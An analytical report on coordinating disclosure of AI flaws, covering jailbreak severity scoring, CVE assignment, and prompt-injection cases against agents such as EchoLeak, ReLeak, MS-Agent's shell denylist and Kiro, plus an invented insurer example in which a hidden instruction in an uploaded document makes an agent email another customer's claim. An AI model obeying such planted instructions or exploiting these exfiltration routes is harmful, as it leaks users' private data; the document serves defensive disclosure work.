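The total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can then raise the level but not lower it, for example because the jailbreak revealed a serious new vulnerability in widely used software or because the developer has no quick way to stop it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

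Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell when no other tool could would have received a high capability score. A model that finds it today scores zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. The score for the same behaviour depends on when it is assessed, so a CJS level should include the assessment date.

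The scale's criteria suit the malware example better than CVSS's do. If a freely available model writes an equally good program without a jailbreak, the report is informational, even if the prompt works on every major chatbot. If the program would save an expert weeks of work, the report is much more serious. But the analyst still needs a specialist to tell these cases apart, and the draft covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help with a jailbreak about chemical weapons.

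Publishing a jailbreak prompt raises its severity score, because a technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public. This is sensible as a measure of present danger, but a developer could cite a secret jailbreak's low score as a reason not to hurry.

Other groups are working on the same problem. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit, has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of that project, argues that OWASP is well suited to host a common standard because developers would otherwise control the scale used to measure their own models. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across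 capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) says the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four questions.

The Forum's proposal could bring more developers onto one scale, but it wouldn't settle who scores the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals, since developers have a reputational reason to score jailbreaks as less severe. Until such a system exists, a coordinator can record and explain its own answers to the four questions, and leave out the CVSS score unless the jailbreak also damages a computer system. Severity can depend more on where the model is deployed than on the prompt. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

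### A guardrail bypass with a CVE ID

Jailbreaks rarely fit the CVE system, but CVE-2026-4399 comes close. Users could get around the restrictions on Millie, a chatbot from 1millionbot, and make it return prohibited information or do things outside its intended purpose.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) reproduces the CVE record, which names INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, as the assigner. INCIBE reserved the ID on 18 March 2026 and published the record on 31 March. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* credits David Utón Amaya with the discovery and lists version 3.6.0 as the fix.

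CVE records have no field for the assigner's reasoning, so the reason for this ID has to be inferred from the description. The harm described is partly financial, because an attacker could run unrelated tasks using 1millionbot's resources or its OpenAI API key, the credential that lets the chatbot use OpenAI's models at 1millionbot's expense. INCIBE probably saw this as misuse of a particular company's service, which is easier to recognise as a security problem than a rude or dangerous answer. The case also had a named product, a vendor that responded and a version to list as fixed.

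CVSS is hard to apply to this flaw. INCIBE scored it 8.7, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. The confidentiality rating might be justified if the prohibited information was secret, but the description doesn't establish that, and the score doesn't reflect the stolen computing time. In the same notice, INCIBE gave only 7.0 to CVE-2026-4400, a conventional access-control flaw of the type that lets users reach other people's data by changing an identifier. Anyone prioritising the two by score would deal with the guardrail bypass first.

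The case is a weak precedent for other jailbreaks. INCIBE assigned the ID before August 2026, when the current CVE rule on bypasses of imperfect detection techniques took effect, and another CNA might now apply that rule. It also mattered that Millie's restrictions belonged to 1millionbot, although the chatbot relied on OpenAI. If Utón Amaya had found a similar bypass in ChatGPT, it would not have been eligible for an ID under OpenAI's policy.

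In the malware example, a coordinator will probably have to work without CVE IDs. It can use its own case number to link the developers' responses, but security tools that track CVE IDs won't pick up the case.

### What counts as a fix

CERT/CC has found that opinions vary more in the AI community than in traditional software, and acknowledges that it isn't always clear what "fixing" an AI vulnerability means. Developers can respond to a jailbreak in three main ways: retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who can use it and how.

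Retraining changes the model itself, so every deployment that uses the new weights gets the improvement. But retraining takes time, may alter behaviour that customers rely on, and can leave the model vulnerable to a reworded prompt. A developer that has released its weights can publish a better version but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

Filters are quicker. Many developers run classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, confirmed the result. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Security researchers are among the people blocked. The Resilient Cyber article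 describes running into Fable 5's filter during a search for academic papers about jailbreaks.

If a filter still let the reported technique through 1% of the time, and each try were independent, someone with 299 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also limit use, for example by monitoring accounts for repeated attempts or reserving risky abilities for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic expects to block Fable 5 from activities such as developing exploits until it can better restrict those activities to known good users. Developers can't enforce these limits on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

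Developers disagree about how much they can repair. Google argues that problems like jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block one class quickly without making the model safe against others. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

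A coordinator can't hold a developer to a standard that nobody can meet, but the two can agree on a narrower one. In the malware example, they might define "fixed" as a success rate below 1% for the reported prompt and a set of reworded versions. If the prompt fails 299 times in a row, the analyst can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. The reworded versions matter more, because a filter that recognises only the original wording would pass the first test but let reworded prompts through. The coordinator should also repeat the test when the developer releases a new model, and describe the outcome as "mitigated on" a certain date rather than "fixed in" a certain version.

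### Publishing a method that may still work

Publishing a software bug gives users a reason to install an update or, as with SGLang, to change their network settings. Users of a hosted chatbot usually have nothing to install. A prompt that triggers a model-behaviour flaw may also work on a model the coordinator never tested, and anyone can copy it without technical skill. The usual argument for publishing after a fixed period, whether or not a fix exists, is therefore weaker for these flaws.

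There are still reasons to disclose the flaw. Businesses that build on an affected model can add their own filters or switch to another model, and governments can judge whether developers respond in time. Secrecy also protects developers from criticism. If finders believe that a developer will suppress their reports, some will post the prompts online, which secrecy was supposed to prevent.

CERT/CC has published notes about model behaviour under quite different conditions. Its 2020 note on misclassification, VU#425163, covered a weakness that researchers had already described in many papers, so there was little to keep secret. There was also no patch to wait for.

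In April 2025 CERT/CC published VU#667211, about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This case was closer to the malware example. The note put the problem on record in one place for all the developers, which separate reports wouldn't have done. It outlined each method briefly without printing a complete prompt, but even an outline can help a skilled reader reconstruct a method.

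Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour a similar division. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let finders discuss their work in general terms once the developer has made a fix or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let finders tell governments and other affected developers during that period.

For the malware example, a reasonable note would list the models tested, the dates, the success rates before and after mitigation, and the kind of harm, but leave out the prompt and the program. Readers couldn't then check the result themselves, so the coordinator could give the prompt to an independent tester and publish the tester's findings. If one developer had stopped the jailbreak and another had refused to act, the coordinator could report this without explaining how to attack the second developer's model. Naming that developer would still show attackers whose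 model was vulnerable, and the coordinator would have to weigh this against the possibility that publicity might press the developer to respond.

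## Handling a report that contains both kinds of flaw

A coordinator can receive a single report with both kinds of flaw when the system is an AI agent, because the agent's software acts on the model's output by running commands, sending messages or changing files. If a stranger's text reaches the model, a weakness in the model's behaviour can trigger a weakness in the software. A jailbroken chatbot, by contrast, only produces text, which a person has to act on before it causes harm.

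### Why agents produce mixed reports

An agent works in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as an email client or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. That result might be a web page, a customer's form or a comment on some code, so strangers can write part of the text the model uses to decide what to do.

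Adir Gruss, a cofounder of the security company Aim Security, considers this the basic design flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes his complaint that "agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'". He thinks a lasting fix could come from training models to separate instructions from data more reliably, or from applications that put mandatory limits on what any agent does.

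*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Willison had already seen this kind of theft in a dozen products. The application and its configuration determine all three conditions, but the theft also requires a model that obeys the attacker's text, so the model's developer and the application's vendor can each reasonably blame the other.

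Even a model that never obeyed strangers wouldn't make the software safe. In July 2026, researchers from Seoul National University and elsewhere described "agent data injection", in which an attacker disguises text as information the agent already trusts, such as a sender's name. According to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*, the agent continues the user's task using the false information and can end up running a stranger's command. Most defences against prompt injection miss this attack because the text contains no instruction for them to detect.

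### MS-Agent and the command filter

MS-Agent, a framework from the Chinese AI platform ModelScope, provides ready-made code for building agents. Its Shell tool lets an agent run operating-system commands. Itamar Yochpaz found that text from a chat prompt or an outside document could reach that tool as a harmful command. The coordinator, CERT/CC, described the flaw (CVE-2026-2256) in vulnerability note VU#431821, *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026).

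CERT/CC places the defect in the `check_safe()` function, which compares each command with a denylist of forbidden patterns and allows anything that doesn't match. Operating systems let the same command be written in many ways, so a denylist is always likely to have gaps. A command that gets past it runs with all the privileges of the MS-Agent process, which may include access to sensitive data or other machines.

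CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published on 2 March, 46 days later, without a patch or a statement from the vendor. It advised users to run such agents in a sandbox or with only the privileges they need. It also suggested replacing the denylist with a strict allowlist, which permits only named commands, and isolating the tools more strongly. Operators can restrict privileges immediately, but ModelScope or a skilled user would have to change the code to add the allowlist.

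CERT/CC's remaining advice was to use MS-Agent only where the content it reads is trusted, validated or sanitised. This is hard to follow because people often want an agent so that it can read documents they haven't checked. The advice also suggests that the model can't be relied on to ignore a stranger's instructions, but the note doesn't discuss the model directly. It doesn't name the model Yochpaz used, give the share of attempts in which the model passed on the attacker's command, or compare it with other models, so an operator can't tell from the note whether switching models would reduce the risk.

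For the shell bug, leaving this out is defensible because the hostile-output test requires the tool to be safe whichever model is attached to it. But even with a perfect allowlist, if the agent is allowed to upload a report, a stranger's text may be able to get it to upload the wrong one using only permitted commands. The advisory could have warned users about that in one sentence.

This flaw would probably qualify for a CVE ID today, because CERT/CC judged the filter insufficient to prevent command injection. A CNA might hesitate, though, because CVE excludes bypasses of imperfect detection techniques and CERT/CC calls denylists "inherently fragile".

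### What Microsoft and Amazon repaired

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private data without the recipient clicking on anything. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

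Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Security waited until 11 June to publish. Gruss told Goldman that the repair took unusually long, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Although Microsoft owned the whole application, it was unclear at first who should repair the flaw.

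Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products to "mitigate" the issue and was adding further layers of defence. Later events suggest that Copilot remained open to injected instructions. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new chains of weaknesses that also let attackers steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft closed the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

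The new attacks got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the finders as saying that "too little progress has been made". This is good evidence that the system as a whole stayed susceptible to prompt injection, but weaker evidence about any particular model, because Microsoft can change both the model and the filters around it. Microsoft describes its protections in Copilot as mitigations that "continue to evolve".

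CVE-2026-21520 affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. According to TechTarget, the security company Capsule found that instructions entered in a SharePoint form could make an agent reveal customer data. The description in the CVE record, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), mentions an exposure of sensitive information but no form, prompt or model. The record carries the general label for command injection, a score of 7.5 out of 10, and a code indicating an official fix to a hosted service. Microsoft therefore fixed something on its side, but readers can't tell from the record whether agents still obey text in forms. Capsule recommended cleaning such input more strictly and having people oversee the agents.

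Amazon gave more detail about Kiro Web, whose record, CVE-2026-136267, is labelled as both command injection and prompt injection. According to the record, in the CIRCL listing for CWE-1427, the service failed to clean content that mixed data with markup. The record lists DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.1, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-coder-next as models that could trigger the flaw by repeating an attacker's content.

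Amazon repaired Kiro Web, but the record includes no change to any of the models, so they presumably still tend to repeat such content. This should now be harmless in Kiro Web, but another coding tool that has the same cleaning error and runs one of these models might still be vulnerable. Because Amazon named the models, a coordinator could work out which other tools to ask about.

Amazon recorded an earlier flaw in the desktop version of Kiro differently. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes weak restrictions on a tool that writes files, and tells users to install version 0.11. Its only hint that a model is involved is the phrase "crafted instructions". Yet The Hacker News reports that hidden text on a web page could trigger the flaw when a developer asked Kiro to summarise the page. Both Kiro cases involve a model reading hostile text, but someone searching for the prompt injection label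 would have no reason to expect this one among the results.

| Case | Who repaired what | What remained of the model's susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent | Nobody had repaired it at publication | Unknown; CERT/CC's note doesn't discuss it |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft changed its own service, finishing in May 2025 | Probably much of it, since similar attacks worked in 2026 |
| Copilot Studio | Microsoft changed its own service | Unknown from the CVE record |
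| Kiro Web | Amazon changed how the service cleans content | Probably all of it, since Amazon reported no change to the models |

### One parent case and a child for each repair

As these records show, parts of a mixed report can get lost when it has a single entry and a single status. A coordinator could track them better with a parent case for the whole report and child cases for its parts. The procedure below is a proposal, though the CVE Program's rules support much of it.

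1. Keep one parent case for the harm that the finder demonstrated. It holds the complete chain of causes and the publication plan.
2. Open a child case for each part that someone could fix independently.
3. Give each child an owner, meaning a named contact at an organisation that can make the change.
4. Agree on one publication date for every part, or write down why two dates would be safer.
5. State in the advisory what the model may still do once the software is repaired.

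The second step is based on the CVE Program's counting rule that vulnerabilities should have different IDs if they can be fixed independently. But another rule treats interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. Its example is a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) that happens only after an integer overflow (a number growing too large to store correctly). Someone could argue that this rule also covers a mixed report, because the theft requires both a model that follows the attacker's instructions and insecure software.

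The comparison fails when we consider each part separately. The denylist in MS-Agent's Shell tool would still have gaps if a different model used the tool, and the original model might still follow instructions from strangers in a product with no shell. The analyst can therefore ask whether fixing one part would leave a weakness in the other worth fixing. If so, each part needs its own child case.

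A child case doesn't have to lead to a CVE ID. When a CNA is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign one ID. If the CNA later finds that it chose the wrong number, it can split the ID, or merge two IDs that should have been one. The coordinator can therefore open child cases freely and leave the number of IDs to the CNA.

One ID can cover several parts of a flaw, as it did with SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain that combined an AI-specific weakness, in which text in a web link becomes a prompt, with two traditional web bugs. A notice from the Thai response team ThaiCERT, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, gives a single ID, CVE-2026-42824, which Microsoft described as command injection. Using one ID did little harm because Microsoft owned every part and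 repaired the service itself. If three organisations had owned the parts, the whole chain could have looked fixed as soon as one of them repaired its own part.

The CVE rules also help coordinators choose owners. If a supplier that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in something its product depends on, it must notify the upstream supplier. If the upstream supplier is also a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign an ID. A framework's vendor therefore shouldn't assign an ID for a flaw in another CNA's model before that CNA has had the chance to do so. CNAs shouldn't assign IDs for products that have never been publicly available, so a flaw in a company's private assistant may need a child case that never gets an ID.

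Separate cases also make testing easier. An analyst can test the software by replacing the model's output with fixed text, which should give the same result every time. But a test of the whole chain can fail by chance, as a jailbreak can. The security company Adversa AI told The Hacker News that an attack on the chatbot Grok worked in 40% of 20 attempts.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent runs on an open-source framework called Tasklane and a model called Corvid, which a third company develops. (The insurer, Tasklane and Corvid are invented.) A finder with two customer accounts uses one to upload a document containing a hidden instruction. The agent then emails a summary of the other account's claim to an outside address. The finder reports this to a coordinator on Monday, 11 January 2027.

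By 13 January the analyst has found three causes. Corvid followed the hidden instruction in 12 of 40 attempts. Tasklane lets an operator restrict which addresses an agent may email, but checks only the main recipient, not anyone copied in. The insurer had set that restriction correctly, but let the agent read every customer's claims when it needed only the claim it was working on.

The analyst opens a parent case and three child cases the next day. Each owner gets the details it needs to fix its part and a short account of the whole chain, so it can see why that part matters.

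| Recipient | On 14 January | On 25 February |
|---|---|---|
| Tasklane's maintainers | The missing check, and a test that works without a model | The joint advisory, with the CVE ID for their part |
| Corvid's developer | The hidden text, complete conversations, settings and results of all 40 attempts | The joint advisory, including the remaining model risk |
| The insurer | The excessive access, the times of the finder's tests, and advice to limit access at once | The joint advisory and the fixed Tasklane version |
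| The finder | Case numbers, the three owners and the planned date | The joint advisory, after checking a draft |
| Other Tasklane users | Nothing yet | The fixed version, the CVE ID and a warning about the model, without the hidden text |

The insurer can act first. On 18 January it limits the agent to the claim it is handling and starts searching its logs for emails to unknown addresses. This child case gets no CVE ID, because the fault is in how one company set up its own system. If the logs show that strangers received real customers' data, the law may require the insurer to notify those customers.

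Tasklane's maintainers send the coordinator a patch on 8 February. The analyst reruns the model-free test, this time with outside addresses in every recipient field, and Tasklane blocks them all. Corvid's developer replies on 15 February that it considers the behaviour a known limitation and won't assign an ID, but expects a better-trained model in April.

The coordinator now has to decide whether to publish on 25 February as planned, 45 days after the report, or wait for the new model. Waiting would leave other Tasklane users without a warning for several more weeks. Publishing the software flaw also reveals little about Corvid, since attackers already know that models can obey hidden text. The coordinator therefore publishes the parent advisory and the Tasklane fix that day, keeps the finder's exact wording private, and schedules a second publication for the model's results. It records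 these reasons in the parent case.

The advisory could describe the remaining risk like this:

> Tasklane 4.2 stops agents from copying messages to addresses the operator has not approved. It does not stop Corvid from obeying instructions hidden in documents, which happened in 12 of 40 tests in January. Operators should give agents access only to the records each task needs.

On 12 April the developer releases the new model, and the analyst tests it with the original text and a set of reworded versions. The model obeys in 2 of 200 attempts. The true rate for that set of wordings could plausibly be as high as 3%. The coordinator adds the result to the advisory and marks the model's child case "mitigated on 12 April" and Tasklane's "fixed in version 4.2".

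### How split cases go wrong

The example goes smoothly because each company accepts that it has something to fix. In practice, the framework's maintainers may say that the model should have ignored the document, while the model's developer may say that the framework should have checked the email. Both may add that the customer shouldn't have connected the agent to so much data. Salesforce responded partly in this way to PipeLeak, a flaw where text in public forms could make its agents leak data. TechTarget reports that Salesforce addressed the issue but emphasised configurations in which a person approves the agent's actions. Critics objected that relying on human approval undermines the point of an autonomous agent.

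Advising customers to require human approval can be sensible, but it moves part of the work to them. A coordinator can get past an argument about blame by asking each party what it would change if nobody else changed anything. Tasklane's maintainers would still need to repair the recipient check, even if they were right about the model.

Vendors can also record a filter as a fix. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance describes Microsoft's response to an earlier report of data theft through a Copilot Studio agent. The finders' prompts stopped working within two months, but their tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that blocked the reported text. The finders couldn't be sure because Microsoft hadn't given details of the repair.

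The coordinator should test reworded prompts before closing the model-behaviour part of a report, as a case involving Copilot in Word shows. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot alter figures in a report and then copy the instructions into the finished file. According to Måløy's timeline, as The Hacker News reports it, Microsoft first blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to GPT-5.5, but neither change removed the weakness. A modified version worked on GPT-5.6 the next day, and the same kind of attack still worked when Måløy published on 28 July 2026, 144 days after the report.

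When a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program lets a CNA treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability or keep it under the existing ID. For a mixed report, the parent case should record which option the CNA chose. Otherwise a later finder may get a new ID for the remaining weakness, and users who read only the first record will think they are safe.

Software repairs can be just as incomplete. Microsoft's server for connecting agents to Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, protected some tools against prompt injection but not the one that returned descriptions of proposed code changes. Two security companies independently found different ways to steal data through Atlassian's assistant Rovo, and The Hacker News could confirm that only one was fixed. If a coordinator had filed both under "Rovo prompt injection", they might have closed the case after the first repair.

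Some developers will close the model part of a report as out of scope. The coordinator can't force them to reopen it, but can keep the child case and mark it "declined by the developer" instead of "resolved". In the worked example, Corvid's developer declined an ID but kept working on the model, so the two decisions need separate entries. If a developer declines to do anything, the advisory has to focus more on what operators can do, such as removing the agent's access to private data.

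Publishing details of either flaw can help attackers, even when everyone cooperates. A patch to an open-source framework is public as soon as the maintainers merge it, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. If the advisory also names the model and describes the document that triggered its flaw, the attacker has most of what they need to exploit products that don't yet have the patch. Publishing the model's flaw first may lead readers to look for tools that act on the model's output without checking it.

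The finders of EchoLeak and ReLeak avoided this by publishing only after Microsoft had closed every route. ReLeak's finders waited 77 days after the first repair and 18 days after the last. The wait did users little harm because Microsoft ran the service it was repairing. Users of downloadable software can't install a fix they haven't heard about, so a long wait for the model's developer could harm them more than an early advisory that leaves out some details.

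### Does splitting hide the combined risk?

One objection is that the procedure splits a serious attack into pieces that look harmless. In the example, one record describes an email check that misses copied recipients, and another describes a model that sometimes follows instructions in documents. A busy administrator could reasonably give either record a low priority, but together the two flaws let a stranger read other people's insurance claims. Microsoft's single critical rating for EchoLeak conveyed that kind of danger much more directly than a set of moderate ratings would have.

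The usual reply is that linked records preserve the connection between the flaws. The CVE Program recommends that CNAs explain how related IDs and fixes fit together when this would make things clearer, and suggests doing so in the description and references. The parent advisory can then describe the whole attack, and each child record can link to it.

I find this reply only partly convincing, because many organisations use software to sort records by score and may never open the linked advisory.

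The score has to reflect the combined danger of both flaws. An analyst can score the software flaw on the assumption that the model will obey an attacker, as the hostile-output test also assumes. Tasklane's record would then get the score for leaking customers' claims, even though the leak also needs Corvid to misbehave.

Amazon's record for Kiro Web works in much this way. It gives the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, counting the full harm of an attacker running commands, although the attack depends on particular models. Under CVSS 4.0 the score is 7.5, and the record marks the attack as needing certain conditions, perhaps because of those models. Such a score overstates the risk for operators whose agents read only trusted documents. Those operators can read in the description why their risk is lower, but an operator who skips a low-scored record may never learn that the two flaws work together.

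## Whether to run one process or two

A coordinator can open linked child cases only if the whole report reaches it. Many reports arrive in pieces or not at all, because organisations use separate channels for software bugs and model behaviour. NVIDIA would reserve CVE IDs almost entirely for software. The SEI wants AI flaws to go through CERT/CC's existing process. Another group, which includes some SEI staff, has built a form that accepts any AI flaw and sends it to whoever might act on it.

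These positions are more compatible than they seem, because NVIDIA is mainly concerned with identifiers, the SEI with coordination, and the form's designers with intake. They conflict most clearly over jailbreaks.

### Keep CVE IDs for software

NVIDIA bases its case on the purpose of CVE IDs, which security teams use to find out whether they run a faulty component and what they can do about it. NVIDIA argues that most of the IDs people propose for models describe a bug in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property that all models share. An ID for a shared property would make the CVE list longer without giving anyone something to fix.

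For any proposed ID, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at inference (calculating an output from an input) in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost every case.

NVIDIA's main analogy is blind SQL injection, an attack on websites that pass a visitor's text to a database without cleaning it. The attacker inserts queries into that text and extracts secrets one bit at a time. The database works as designed, so the fault is the website's. In the same way, NVIDIA argues, a jailbroken model is applying its training as usual, and the application around it should have controlled access or detected the hostile prompt.

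The analogy works well for the assistant that leaked invoices through an image address, because the mail program could have refused to load the image. It works less well for a jailbreak, because application developers can't reliably block one. A web developer can prevent database injection every time by keeping a visitor's text separate from the database command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and developers must rely on filters that catch only some hostile prompts. If the same company makes the chatbot and the model, blaming one instead of the other also doesn't change who has to act.

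NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to attacks that reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It would have the operator counter them with measures such as query monitoring and differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. But developers often add that noise during training, which changes the model itself, so the boundary between model and application is less clear than NVIDIA's reasoning assumes.

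NVIDIA also relies only on the part of the CVE definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability, although the part about security policy might cover a jailbreak. This weakens the claim that model flaws fall outside the definition, but it doesn't affect the practical objection to useless entries. Deliberately poisoned weights are an exception to that objection because users can identify and replace them. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and files came from is often the better remedy.

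### Use the process that already exists

According to Carnegie Mellon University, Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI wants AI flaws to go through CERT/CC's process because CERT/CC can check other vendors' products for the same weakness. It already has a case platform and experience with embargoes, which a separate AI body would have to build.

CERT/CC has also seen other technologies that looked like exceptions. In 2014 and 2015 it studied internet-connected devices and listed what made their flaws hard to handle, and it later found that many items on the list also applied to AI. For example, device makers build in drivers they can't inspect, and AI companies do much the same with other companies' models. Vendors new to disclosure also tend to be surprised by it, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief. McIlvenny similarly compares AI to industrial control systems and cloud computing,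 whose specialists also had to join up with the security field.

Before chatbots became popular, two CERT/CC researchers considered giving CVE IDs to flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) traced the consequences from discovery to response. Academics knew a great deal about these flaws but had no clear way to reach the people who ran the affected systems. An ID might give the two groups something to talk about and help researchers learn about security teams' practical concerns.

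By 2024, Householder and other SEI staff had enough real cases to write *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues cite it in *FLARE-AI* (2026) as evidence that coordinators have begun to bring AI flaws into their existing work, but add that people who report AI flaws still rarely use coordinators.

CISA takes a similar view. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring call AI a type of software and want its engineers to adopt CVE IDs, but accept that some problems, such as altered inputs that fool a model, will remain specific to AI. Their support isn't quite independent, because Spring also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* drew on a wider group, including companies' AI testers and legal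 specialists, and also favoured extending existing security processes to AI.

A flaw in a connected camera may be hard to patch, but an engineer can usually find the faulty code. CERT/CC's experience with this earlier technology therefore doesn't show what would count as fixing a model.

### Accept every flaw, then send it on

Cattell and colleagues think machine learning differs too much from ordinary software for the existing process to work without major changes. Every model makes mistakes, so someone has to decide when mistakes add up to a flaw. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails might only call for more training data. But a simple method for getting any email past the filter would count as a flaw.

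Their proposed process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), uses the vendor's own description of a model as the standard for judging it. The vendor publishes an extended model card, which sets out what the model is for, how well it should work, and which known problems the vendor won't fix soon. For example, a vendor might state that its malware detector flags no more than 0.1% of harmless files and misses no more than 10% of malicious ones. A finder submits inputs and outputs as evidence that the model's behaviour contradicts the card. The vendor checks whether the examples support the finder's claim and whether the behaviour does contradict the card.

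The vendor can reject a report on statistical grounds, for instance if the finder has picked unrepresentative examples. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which can examine data that the vendor wants to keep confidential. If the report succeeds, the system stores the examples and periodically tests later versions of the model with them to check whether the flaw has returned.

A vendor could avoid most reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the detailed model card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a base model that Mistral intended other companies to build on. The same behaviour might count as a flaw in Llama 2 but not in Mistral's model. To limit this, they propose that a use should come into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the vendor intended, though they don't say how many people would be enough.

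An event at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference tested the approach. Participants received model cards and filed reports with statistical support, and a panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider this proof that the approach is feasible at scale. But everyone at the event had agreed to take part, so it couldn't show whether the process would work with a vendor that ignores the panel.

A 2024 workshop then brought AI researchers together with security specialists, including McIlvenny. It led to a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which McIlvenny co-wrote. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the participants wanted standardised reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better ways to share what finders discover. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets support adapting security's methods to other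 kinds of AI flaw. Their employer, HackerOne, runs disclosure programmes for companies, so it has both relevant experience and a commercial interest in that outcome.

FLARE-AI, the reporting site that connects to CERT/CC's VINCE platform, grew out of that work. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

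The first two answers determine which questions appear next and whether the report is for a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI blocks the report and directs the person to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

All other reports need six pieces of information: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, and a reporter can fill in up to 30 fields. The reporter can download the result without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default. It can convert a report into CERT/CC's format, so an analyst doesn't have to retype it.

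The three opening questions don't cover where the fault lies. Someone reporting an unexploited GPU leak and someone reporting a new jailbreak would both answer that the flaw hasn't caused harm but that an attacker could use it, so both reports could reach VINCE as vulnerabilities. Later fields on the type and cause of the flaw may help, but the analyst would still have to apply something like the hostile-output and sound-software tests.

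### Does an identifier help without a patch?

An identifier can help defenders even when there is no patch, provided it lets them recognise the problem and respond in another way. No vendor could patch the cryptographic algorithm behind CVE-2004-2761, but administrators could look for it in their systems and replace it. The SGLang flaws had IDs before fixes were available, and operators could restrict access to their servers in the meantime.

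Poisoned weights fit this pattern, and so might a serious flaw in one version of a downloadable model, but flaws in hosted chatbots mostly don't. Cattell and colleagues point out that users can't easily see which version of a hosted chatbot they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the vendor fixes it. Most security teams would therefore learn from a CVE ID for a hosted chatbot jailbreak only that a problem had once occurred on another company's computers.

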